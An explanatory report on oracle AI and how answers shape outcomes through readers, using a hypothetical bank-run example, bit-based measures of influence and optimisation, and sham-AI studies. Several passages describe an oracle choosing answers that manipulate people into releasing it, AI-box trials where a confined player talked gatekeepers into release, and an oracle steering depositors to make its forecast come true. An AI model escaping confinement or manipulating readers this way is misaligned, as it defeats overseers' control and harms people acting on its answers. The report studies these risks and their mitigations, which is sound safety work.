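# How an AI system's answers shape the future through the people who read them

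## A system that can only answer, and the people who read it

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that is allowed only to answer questions. It cannot move machinery, send messages of its own or spend money. The proposal grew out of debates in the 2000s about how to control a machine far more intelligent than its builders. The reasoning was that such a machine could do little harm if it could only answer questions. But people ask an oracle questions because they mean to use the answers, so an answer helps to change the world through what they do differently afterwards.

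### Where the idea came from

The wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By December 2005, members of a mailing list on advanced AI were already arguing about the oracle as his idea. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) told them he had no settled opinion, but he liked that an oracle's goal looked easier to specify. The rival plan of the day was to build an AI with the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it on reflection, which is very hard to specify. It looked much easier to write an instruction to find the most accurate answer within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask the oracle for advice before building anything more ambitious. The message Bostrom was replying to included an objection from another member, Michael Wilson,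 who warned that whoever asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality "using you as intermediary".

The fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering, and reviews methods of controlling one. It cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AI systems left free to act. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), gives two reasons to expect oracles to be safer. First, a system sealed in a box has no factory with which to build a way out. Second, people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, so they could never agree on what a safe one is. But they could all accept that a safe oracle stays in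 its box and answers questions accurately, a shorter specification that leaves out nearly everything they disagree about.

### From the answer to the outcome

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, somebody asks an oracle, "Will this bank fail by Friday?" The system may answer only yes or no, and its operators publish the answer either way. Without the system, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If the answer is yes, depositors queue for their money, other banks stop lending to the bank, and the chance rises to 90%. If the answer is no, nervous depositors calm down and the chance falls to 5%.

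The events form a chain:

question → answer → reader's belief → reader's act → outcome

A reader here is anyone who sees the answer and may act on it. The output channel is the route by which the answer leaves the system. One can describe this channel by listing the two answers it can carry.

Influence can fail at any step. Perhaps nobody reads the answer. Readers may not believe it because the system's last three answers were wrong, or they may believe it but have no money in the bank. Or they may all withdraw their savings on Wednesday, and the central bank may lend enough to cover the withdrawals. So the 90% depends on these depositors, how far they trust the system, and the bank's reserves. The same "yes" about a different bank might change nothing.

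The line above leaves out the bank's financial condition, which affects the outcome directly, whatever anyone reads, and also affects the answer if the oracle is reasonably accurate. Suppose a researcher collects a hundred past yes answers and finds that most of the banks in question failed. Some failed because of the answer, while others were already failing, which is why the oracle answered yes. To separate these two groups of failures, one has to imagine setting the answer to yes regardless of the bank's condition and then trace the effects. Researchers on causality call this an intervention and write it do(answer = yes), to distinguish it from learning that the answer was yes.

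For example, a thermometer reading of −5 °C is good evidence that the pond has frozen, but painting −5 on the dial would not freeze it. The bank's 90% and 5% are interventional probabilities, which give the chance of failure if somebody sets the public answer and leaves the rest of the bank's situation unchanged.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which proposes a safe predictor. When the system takes in data, only its estimates change. Publishing one of its predictions, however, is an event in the world with its own consequences, and the paper represents it as a variable set from outside.

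### Why a perfect box leaves the problem standing

Confinement closes every route to the outcome except the one that runs through the readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, put the difficulty in a form that is nearly a tautology: assume that the box is perfect, so that the system has no other means of acting, and still "the AI can affect the world through its answers". (A perfect box is generous to begin with. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, points out that even a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on things outside the room.)

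Armstrong and O'Rourke then model a worst case. After the question, the system picks one output from a finite list. Nearly all the outputs simply end the episode, but at least one, labelled *e*, leads people to release the system, which earns it the highest reward. A system that maximises reward therefore picks *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their assumptions guarantee this result. They assume the worst because nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, and they reason that a design which is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. Their two remedies are to shorten the list of permitted answers and to reward the system only when nobody reads its answer.

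There is little direct evidence on how likely it is that an output like *e* exists. Armstrong reports five informal trials in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played the confined machine and argued by text with a human gatekeeper, who stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. Three of the five gatekeepers let him out. The result is surprising, but five conversations with one persuader and $10 at stake are weak evidence, and a whole conversation can carry much more information than a single answer. Armstrong also describes a slower danger that needs no trickery, in which an economy may come to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody dares to switch it off.

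Armstrong and O'Rourke's model also leaves out the reader. An output leads straight to release or to the end of the episode. That may be a fair simplification for a question about escape, but it would hide what matters in the bank example. There, the operators keep the box shut and the depositors act within their rights, yet the chance of failure still goes from 20% to 90%.

### Counting in bits

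To compare one answer's effect with another's, it helps to have a common unit, and information theory supplies one.

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. For the bank with no system, the distribution is 0.2 for failure and 0.8 for survival.

A *bit* is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If one of eight banks is going to fail, and each is equally likely to, learning which one gives three bits, since eight halves to four, four to two and two to one. More generally, learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely events give more information. If a bank has a 0.2 probability of failing, learning that it failed gives 2.32 bits, while learning that it survived gives 0.32.

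*Entropy* is the average of these amounts over a whole distribution, H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*), and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. For the bank with no system, it is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin and zero for an outcome that is certain.

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). Let Q be the distribution for the bank with no system and P the distribution after a public yes. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8), or 1.95 − 0.30 = 1.65 bits. One can read this as the average extra surprise for someone who still expects a 20% chance after the answer has made it 90%. The order matters, since exchanging P and Q gives 1.97 bits.

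| Situation | Chance of failure | Entropy of the outcome (bits) | KL divergence from "no system" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Public yes | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.65 |
| Public no | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Both answers made the outcome less uncertain, but one pushed the bank towards failure and the other pushed it away. Neither of the last two columns shows this difference, which is the first thing a depositor would want to know.

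*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. For answers and outcomes, it is the entropy of the outcome before one learns the answer, minus the average entropy afterwards, so it depends on how often each answer comes up. Suppose the operators secretly replace the oracle with a fair coin and publish yes on heads and no on tails, while the public goes on trusting it. Overall, the bank fails with probability (0.9 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475, which has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. After the answer is published, the average entropy is (0.47 + 0.29)/2 = 0.38 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.62 bits. The coin has no connection with the bank's finances, so all 0.62 bits come from the answer's effect on the people who read it. With a real oracle, which examines the bank before answering, part of the mutual information would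 come from ordinary foresight.

### Influence and steering

The coin has a large effect on the bank but is not aiming at anything, so this report distinguishes influence from steering. *Influence* is the change an answer makes to the probabilities of future outcomes, compared with a stated baseline. So far, that baseline has been the situation with no system. *Steering* is influence that the answer was selected for, either by the system or by the training that produced it.

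A thermometer outside a kitchen window influences a family without steering them. They put on their coats because it reads 2 °C, but it would read 2 °C however they responded to cold weather.

However, selection can introduce steering without any change to the instrument. An ice-cream seller might hang up ten cheap thermometers in turn, note his takings under each, and keep the one that did best. That one will probably read too high. The thermometer has no purpose, but the readings on his stall are high because high readings sell ice cream. Bengio and colleagues forbid the machine-learning equivalent, where developers choose among saved versions of a model based on what happened after deployment. They allow their predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers, because that is still forecasting, but they want to exclude predictions made in order to bring something about.

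From outside, the two can look identical. Suppose one system estimates how likely the bank is to fail if nobody publishes anything, arrives at 20%, and answers no. A second system earns a reward whenever its answer turns out to be right. A yes would turn out right 90% of the time and a no 95% of the time, so it answers no as well. The word is the same, the depositors react in the same way, and the bank ends up with a 5% chance of failing. Only the second answer owes its selection to what it does to the depositors. To see this, make the depositors more excitable, so that a public yes would bring the bank down 99% of the time, and leave everything else alone. The second system switches to yes. The first still answers no, because its 20% never depended on how people react to an announcement. (The test needs care with a system asked outright what a published yes would do. Its honest answer ought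 to move from 90% to 99%.)

The example also weakens the argument from agreement. Rival groups may well all agree on an oracle that answers accurately, but accuracy doesn't determine which answer it should give about this bank, because either answer would probably come true.

Yudkowsky doubts that answering can be free of goals. He argues that right answers are rare among possible answers, so a system that finds them is already a powerful optimiser, and he regards a powerful optimiser that does not share human values as dangerous even if it only "wants" to answer. Bengio and colleagues address a similar worry by optimising the system against a fixed body of data, with no reward that depends on what happens after it answers. If that works, a system can be very good at finding right answers and still influence the world only as a thermometer does, through the people who read it. It is not yet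 known whether this works, and one important part of the design, the processing of the training data, exists so far only as a set of requirements.

This raises three questions. How should one measure an answer's influence, given that the size of that influence depends on the baseline? How much can a system change, or steer, when it must pick its answer from a short list or can say only yes or no? Does keeping the list short guarantee that the system is safe?

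## Measuring how far a system narrows the outcome

The bit counts for the bank don't depend on which outcome someone prefers, so they are the same for a saver with money in it and a speculator who has bet on its collapse. People who study optimisation (any process that pushes the world towards some outcomes at the expense of others) usually account for preferences by ranking the outcomes first.

### Optimisation power

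Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, builds a measure from two inputs. One is a preference order, which lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and may contain ties. The other is a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation were going on. Once an outcome x has occurred, one adds up the reference probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and takes the negative logarithm:

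OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are 16 outcomes, all equally likely by default. If the best one occurs, only one outcome in 16 is at least as good, so the optimisation power is 4 bits. The second best scores 3 bits (two in 16), the fourth best 2, the eighth best 1, and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Dropping from first place to second lowers the score by a whole bit, while dropping from fifteenth to sixteenth lowers it by less than a tenth of a bit. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the interesting cases are so improbable. For example, someone would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

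This formula scores a single outcome. When an action's result is uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, averages the score over the possible outcomes. For the bank, the reference distribution here is the one with no system, in which survival has a probability of 0.8. A saver ranks survival first, so survival scores 0.32 bits and failure scores 0. A public no makes survival 95% likely and scores 0.31 bits on average, while a public yes scores 0.03. The speculator ranks failure first, so for him failure scores 2.32 bits, a public yes averages 2.09 and a public no averages 0.12.

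The measure now accounts for direction, but its average is above zero even without a system. With no system, the saver's score is 0.26 bits and the speculator's is 0.46. Similarly, pure chance averages 1.23 bits across the 16 outcomes because a random outcome sometimes ranks near the top. An average score therefore means little until one subtracts the score for doing nothing.

### Choosing the ranking and the reference

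Anyone who chooses the preference ranking after seeing the outcome can make any outcome look like a great success. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin flipped 30 times with a random-looking result. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it achieved 30 bits. His answer is to count the length of the preference's description against the explanation. Specifying a random-looking sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so saying that a mind wanted it doesn't shorten the account. "It wanted heads every time" is much shorter, and would shorten the account if 30 heads came up, but there must also be no simpler explanation. If a coin always comes up heads, one can just say so without mentioning what the coin wants. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic test because the result depends on how much the observer knows. A powerful enough mind could predict a human being from the workings of the brain,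 without needing to mention the human's goals.

A commenter on his post pointed out that a high score alone does not show that an optimiser is present. If any optimiser present would be strong enough to score at least 100 bits, then an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The score gives the probability of doing at least this well by luck. Inferring an optimiser also requires knowing how probable this particular result would be if an optimiser were present.

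The reference distribution causes more trouble in practice. A robot that tidies a room scores 11 bits if the room would otherwise have had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy by evening. The same robot scores 1 bit if a housemate tidies the room every other day anyway. Treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose which outcomes to list. If they add a million outcomes in which the laws of physics break down and rank them last, even the worst of the original 16 outcomes scores almost 16 bits.

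It is also not always clear how to leave the optimiser out. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score your friend's driving, you need a distribution in which the car turns at random. You get that by removing the driver's competence from your own model of the trip, which requires already knowing which part of the model represents it. The measure can therefore check a suspected optimiser but is not much help in finding one.

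*Do-Divergence* uses a more principled reference, in which the system takes the same actions with the same frequencies but independently of what it observes. Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a small door. A blind demon opens and closes the door just as often, but at moments unrelated to the molecules. The KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes under the two demons is at most the mutual information between the sighted demon's actions and its observations. A blind version of the bank oracle would publish yes and no as often as the real one, regardless of the state of the bank.

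The score doesn't depend on effort under any of these choices. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are vastly different. This is a defect for anyone who wants to measure skill or exertion, but it seems right for an oracle, because "yes" is no harder to print than "no" and the depositors care about what happens after the answer.

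### Putting the size of a preference into the score

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, so a score based on it can be higher for a gamble than for a sure outcome that the person would prefer. Suppose somebody values three equally likely outcomes at 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome has an expected value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

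The numbers 0, 3 and 4 are a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can describe that person as maximising expected utility. The choices don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, which are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The values 100, 130 and 140 describe the same person as 0, 3 and 4, so a sound measure of optimisation ought to give the same result for both.

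*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing shares of probability with shares of utility. It measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome up, then takes the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This passes the rescaling test. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores zero because it and the best outcome together supply the whole total.

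Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits and the middle one's to 0.58, although nothing that can happen has changed. Under the review's own definition, such an addition raises scores back towards Yudkowsky's figures, instead of pushing them arbitrarily low as the review warns it can, because the difference between 3 and 4 is tiny compared with a drop of 1,000. The review's objection still holds, because an impossible catastrophe shouldn't affect the score.

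John Wentworth showed how to convert utility exactly into bits. Give each outcome x a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power u(x), where u is the utility function, and call this distribution the target. Maximising expected utility then means minimising the cross-entropy between the actual distribution and the target, which is the average surprise of someone who expects outcomes to follow the target. Each extra unit of expected utility lowers the cross-entropy by one bit. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so the number of bits is too. If a saver values survival at 1 and failure at 0, a public answer of "no" is 0.85 bits better than a public "yes". If she values survival at 10 instead, it is 8.5 bits better.

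There is a general reason for these failures. Suppose that one wants to score actions, given a default distribution and a utility function, in a way that meets six conditions:

1. A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it alone too.
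4. An action scores zero if it leaves expected utility at its default level.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If a coin, fair or biased, chooses between two actions, the score is the weighted average of their scores.

The sixth condition means that the score of an action is an average of numbers attached to the separate outcomes. By the fifth, those numbers rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two sets of numbers with this property can differ only in zero and unit, and the fourth condition settles the zero. What remains is expected utility, measured from the default, in some unit. (This sets aside a person who is indifferent between all outcomes.)

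The known impossibility result combines this argument with a seventh, informal requirement that the measure offer some insight expected utility does not. This is weaker than a proof that no measure exists. Dividing the change in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes satisfies all six conditions, and nobody has ruled out a better unit that also meets the seventh requirement. Yudkowsky's measure violates the first, fourth and fifth conditions.

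Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the sixth. He uses KL divergence to measure the disturbance an action causes, regardless of anyone's goals. An action that improves matters gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good result, so a large disturbance that brings a small gain earns very little. If the action makes matters worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss. The bank has only two outcomes, so there is only one way to reach a given chance of survival, and the scores are KL divergences with a plus or minus sign. The table gives all three measures from the saver's point of view.

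| Situation | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged (bits) | Change in expected utility, as a share of the gap | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Public yes | 0.03 | −0.70 | −1.65 |
| Public no | 0.31 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

For the speculator, Garrabrant's measure gives +1.97 bits to a public yes and −0.14 to a public no. The last two columns show the same people gaining and losing. In Yudkowsky's column, even the answer that ruins the saver has a small positive score.

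### Narrowing without a ranking

Wentworth also uses KL divergence without specifying a preference among outcomes. A marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. After somebody turns the box on its side, shakes it and puts it down, the marble is equally likely to be in any of the four slots along the lower edge. The probability of each of those slots has risen from 1/16 to 1/4, so the divergence is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Counting halvings gives the same answer, since halving 16 slots twice leaves four.

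This version needs only two distributions for the marble, one before the shake (or without it) and one after. It would still give 2 bits if the shake had confined the marble to the four slots its owner least wanted. It also fails if the reference distribution rules out something that then happens, because the divergence becomes infinite. It is convenient because it works at any point in a chain of causes, and Wentworth proved that the number of bits never grows from one link to the next.

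Shaking the box confines the marble, but it would be strange to say that the box has a goal. In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system by how it behaves over time. Such a system tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction, and it continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers the whole system, so one need not first divide it into an optimiser and what it optimises. Applying it requires knowing what *would* have happened from other starting points, which a single outcome cannot show. The definition gives no number, so one still has to judge how small the target set must be and how large the basin.

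Three cases pull the two approaches apart.

Suppose a lorry carries a bottle of water along a bad road, and without a cap the bottle would arrive full once in 64 trips. With the cap on, it always arrives full, so for anyone who wants the water the cap achieves 6 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky would not describe this in terms of a goal, because "the cap blocks the opening" is a complete explanation. Flint's definition excludes the cap because there is no larger basin from which the water would return to the target state. The water stays in the bottle if it starts there, but if it spills onto the floor of the lorry, no amount of jolting will bring it back.

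Suppose a ball rolls across a floor that slopes from every side towards a hole covering 1/32 of its area. If an observer expects the ball to stop anywhere with equal probability, its landing in the hole counts as 5 bits of narrowing, but it counts as zero for someone who has seen the slope and already expects that result. Under Flint's definition, the ball and floor are a weak optimising system because the ball ends up in the hole from any starting point and rolls back after a nudge. The definition is therefore broad enough to include systems without anything like a mind.

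Suppose a town has 16 squares, and every New Year's Eve a website forecasts where the crowd will gather. The website's staff choose the square by rolling a 16-sided die, and everyone goes there because people like company. If we rank the forecast square first, the result scores 4 bits, the same as if someone had bribed the staff to name it. Over many years, the crowds are spread evenly over the squares, just as they would be if the townspeople rolled the die themselves. The long-run divergence is therefore zero, and the outcome is narrowed only relative to each year's forecast.

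The town also meets Flint's definition. People set out from all over it, take another street if one is closed, and still reach the right square. But the system is robust only against disturbances to the people. If somebody changes the number on the website at noon, the whole crowd goes to a different square. Flint treats this as a separate property, retargetability, which a system has if a small change can give it a new target. The townspeople do all the work of reaching the square, including getting around closed streets and through the snow. The website supplies only a number between 1 and 16, chosen by a die roll that favored no square.

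### From a narrow outcome to an aim

Computing the scores in this section does not require knowing who or what produced the outcome. The scores are therefore suitable for measuring influence, but they cannot show that anything steered the outcome, since rolling a die can also produce a score of 4 bits.

Does a narrow outcome at least show that the system had looked at the world? A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 gives a partial answer. Call a policy blind if its actions don't depend on the state of the world. The theorem says that

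reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction by any blind policy + mutual information between state and action

so each bit beyond the blind allowance requires a bit of information about the world. Unfortunately the allowance can be large. Someone who stays at home in all weathers makes it perfectly predictable whether he will get wet, and needs no forecast to do it. The bank is no better. An operator who publishes yes without opening the accounts lowers the entropy of the outcome from 0.72 bits to 0.47.

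Proving more about a system requires stronger evidence of its competence than one narrow outcome. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, and assume that every way in which actions might lead from state to state is equally likely beforehand. Seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some reward then provides exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, for any reward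 that isn't constant. With 16 states and four actions, that is 32 bits.

These theorems connect success with knowledge, but an oracle's knowledge is less troubling than how the oracle might use it. People consult an oracle because it has a model of the world, which may include its readers. Finding such a model wouldn't show whether the oracle uses it to choose its answers.

Other recent work tries to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a causal model of the system, treats one variable as the decision, and proposes a utility function. The better one can predict the decision by assuming that it serves that function, the more goal-directed it counts as. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. An agent scores 1 if it reaches that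 level, 0 if it matches random behaviour, and below 0 if it does worse. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the highest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The honest oracle from the bank example is a hard case for such a score. If the supposed task is to keep the bank open, random answers would give the bank a 52.5% chance of survival, and the best available answer would give it 95%. The oracle's answer of no achieves 95%, so it scores 1, as if it were completely dedicated to saving the bank, even though the depositors' reactions played no part in its choice. The second system in that example, which aimed to be proved right, also says no and scores 1. The definition guards against this mistake by applying to agents that receive the task as part of their input. If the honest oracle is given the task of making the bank fail and still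 answers no, its score falls to −1.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that any refinement is unlikely to produce an objective measure. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in the prediction-based definition, and concludes that a score can only indicate how well a formal model of goals fits the system. The bank example supports this for a single answer, because "wants the bank to survive", "wants to be right" and "reports its estimate" are all consistent with the system answering "no". These descriptions may not fit equally well once someone has changed the circumstances.

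Differences in ability also complicate the measurement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had a language model find its way to a goal on a grid and compared its moves with the optimal ones. The task stayed the same, but the moves got worse with larger grids, more obstacles and more distant goals. Anyone who judged how strongly the model pursued the goal from its moves alone would have concluded that it pursued the goal less strongly whenever the maze got harder.

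*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps it stable. Making the bank's depositors more excitable was one such test. With a real bank, the operators would have to give a copy of the oracle a false description of the depositors, and the result would be informative only if the copy could not tell that the description was false.

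## What a constant answer does, and what it is compared with

An oracle that a fault has left stuck on the word "no" would pass any test of this sort. It would give the same answer if the operators described the depositors falsely or asked about a different bank. Its answer doesn't depend on how anyone will react, so it isn't steering the depositors, though it may still influence them a great deal. If somebody broke it on purpose to keep the bank open, that person is steering them.

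### Zero information and a different outcome

The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either. A constant answer is fully predictable, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with the bank's accounts, Friday's outcome or anything else.

But if the public believes the stuck answer is an ordinary one, depositors react as they would to a working oracle. A constant "no" lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 5% (0.14 bits of KL divergence), and a constant "yes" raises it to 90% (1.65 bits).

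Both results are correct because they come from different comparisons. Mutual information compares each answer with the others the system might have given, and here there are no others. The KL divergence compares the situation with the machine to the situation without it. (So 1.65 bits from a single possible answer breaks no theorem, since the limits on a channel concern the differences between its answers.)

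The missing information appears when the machine's presence is treated as a variable. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the operators install the machine that always answers yes. The bank then fails with an overall probability of 0.55, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Knowing how the coin landed reduces the average uncertainty to 0.595 bits, so the coin and the outcome share about 0.40 bits of information. With a machine that always answers no, they share only 0.04 bits.

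### Why readers respond

Suppose a depositor thinks her bank has a 20% chance of failing. She believes the oracle answers yes for 90% of the banks that are going to fail and for 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise her estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and a no should lower it to about 3%. A yes raises her estimate because she thinks it is nine times as likely if the bank is going to fail as if it isn't. If the oracle is stuck on yes, that answer is equally likely either way, and a reader who knew this would stay at 20%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the oracle is stuck on yes, and that it is otherwise as accurate as she believed, a yes raises her estimate only to 30%.

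Her belief therefore changes because she is wrong about the machine, and she may stay wrong for a long time. She can't detect the fault from the machine's accuracy, because a no that the public believes comes true 95% of the time. She has to notice that it never gives any other answer. A machine stuck on no can go unnoticed far longer than one stuck on yes. If a working oracle would say yes about one bank in five, it has an 11% chance of saying no ten times in a row, but only about one chance in ten million of saying yes ten times in a row.

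A machine's presence can also change what people check, whatever it prints. A household that installs a smoke alarm may stop looking at the stove before bed. If the alarm has no battery, its silence amounts to a constant "no fire", and the family may be less safe than it was without an alarm. Similarly, an analyst who used to go through the bank's accounts may leave the job to the oracle. The invented 5% and 90% include both this effect and the effect on depositors' beliefs.

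Some constant answers work even on people who know the answers never change. A sign at a railway crossing reads LOOK BOTH WAYS every day. Drivers learn nothing from it, but it gets some drivers to look when they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Machines that did nothing

Researchers in human–computer interaction have built supposed AI systems that give no help, to look for an equivalent of the placebo effect, in which patients feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. The systems do nothing useful, so any change must come from what people think they are doing. Studies of useful advice cannot isolate this effect.

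Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to rearrange jumbled letters into words. They told one group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and another that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and set the difficulty to suit. A control group expected no adjustment. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or barely tried, which left 255 of the 369 recruits. The first group predicted better performance for themselves than the controls did, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no clear effect on these ratings. Accuracy was 71% in the first group, 68% in the webcam group and 71% among the controls,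 and neither group differed significantly from the controls.

In a second experiment, 75 of 100 recruits did 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without, but solved 61% (about 24) either way. Doing the puzzles lowered their opinion of their performance by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still thought they had done better with the AI.

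Anyone in the first experiment's error group could have tested the story by getting a puzzle wrong and seeing whether an easier one followed. Yet this group agreed more strongly than the controls that the puzzles had adapted (4.3 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Kosch and colleagues conclude that people did not check whether the system worked, and suggest that an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake may have influenced them more than all the times one didn't.

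*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a small change in performance. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes on their fingers that supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. With the sham AI "active", they took 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.07% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35% when it was "inactive". The speed and accuracy figures come from 58 of the 64 people analysed. Practice made a bigger difference, with people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions to allow for this.

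About half the participants had read that the AI worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. They still expected to do better with it, and the gain didn't depend on which description they had read. In an online follow-up that measured only expectations, all 90 participants received the negative description. They remained optimistic about their speed and overall performance, but those who had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI than without it.

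The most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), found a large effect on expectations and none on anything else. In it, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which was described to them as an ordinary mouse, as one with predictive AI, and as one that an AI controlled partly through a sensor under the other hand. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for either AI version. Workload ratings, usability ratings and throughput showed no reliable difference. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the supposed AI versions. A gap of 1% is about the size of the gain in reaction time that Kloft and colleagues found, and 28 people are too few to distinguish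 it from chance, so the two studies don't really conflict.

Performance hardly changed, possibly because clicking and spelling take skill as well as optimism. A bank run requires no skill. If depositors expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, they can make it fail, so a machine that changed only their expectations could still cause the failure. The experiments did not test this, because no participant had savings at stake or had to guess what a crowd would do.

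### When readers find out

If the depositors had known from the start that the machine was stuck, they would have learned nothing from its answer, and the bank's chance of failing would have stayed near 20%. But suppose the machine printed yes on Monday and the operators admit the fault on Wednesday, when there is already a queue outside the bank and other banks have stopped lending to it. A depositor who hears the admission may still withdraw her savings if she thinks the people around her haven't heard it, because their withdrawals alone can make the bank fail. The correction works fully only if everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

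If the machine had been printing "no" for months, its readers would also learn from the admission that nobody had been watching the bank, and the chance of failure might rise above 20%.

The sham-AI studies offer only limited evidence about how disclosure would change the effect. Kloft and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had believed in the AI. Of the 64 participants, 27 said yes, 27 said partly and 10 said no, and the gain in speed was no smaller among the doubters. But they answered after the researchers had revealed the trick, when it is easy to remember having been suspicious. Researchers would need to tell participants about the sham beforehand to find out how much of the effect remains.

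### Four baselines for one answer

The effect attributed to a stuck machine depends heavily on the baseline. One baseline is having no system. Another is silence, where people ask the machine about the bank but it prints nothing. Depositors who are used to an answer by noon may take this as a bad sign, so suppose silence gives the bank a 40% chance of failing (another invented number). A third baseline is a random permitted answer. A fourth is the world as it was when the question arrived, with the bank open on Monday morning.

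| Baseline | Chance of failure under it | A constant no changes this by | A constant yes changes this by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 20% | −15 points (0.14 bits) | +70 points (1.65 bits) |
| Silence | 40% | −35 points (0.48 bits) | +50 points (0.79 bits) |
| Yes or no by the toss of a coin | 47.5% | −42.5 points (0.65 bits) | +42.5 points (0.59 bits) |
| The bank as it was on Monday | 0% | +5 points (infinite) | +90 points (infinite) |

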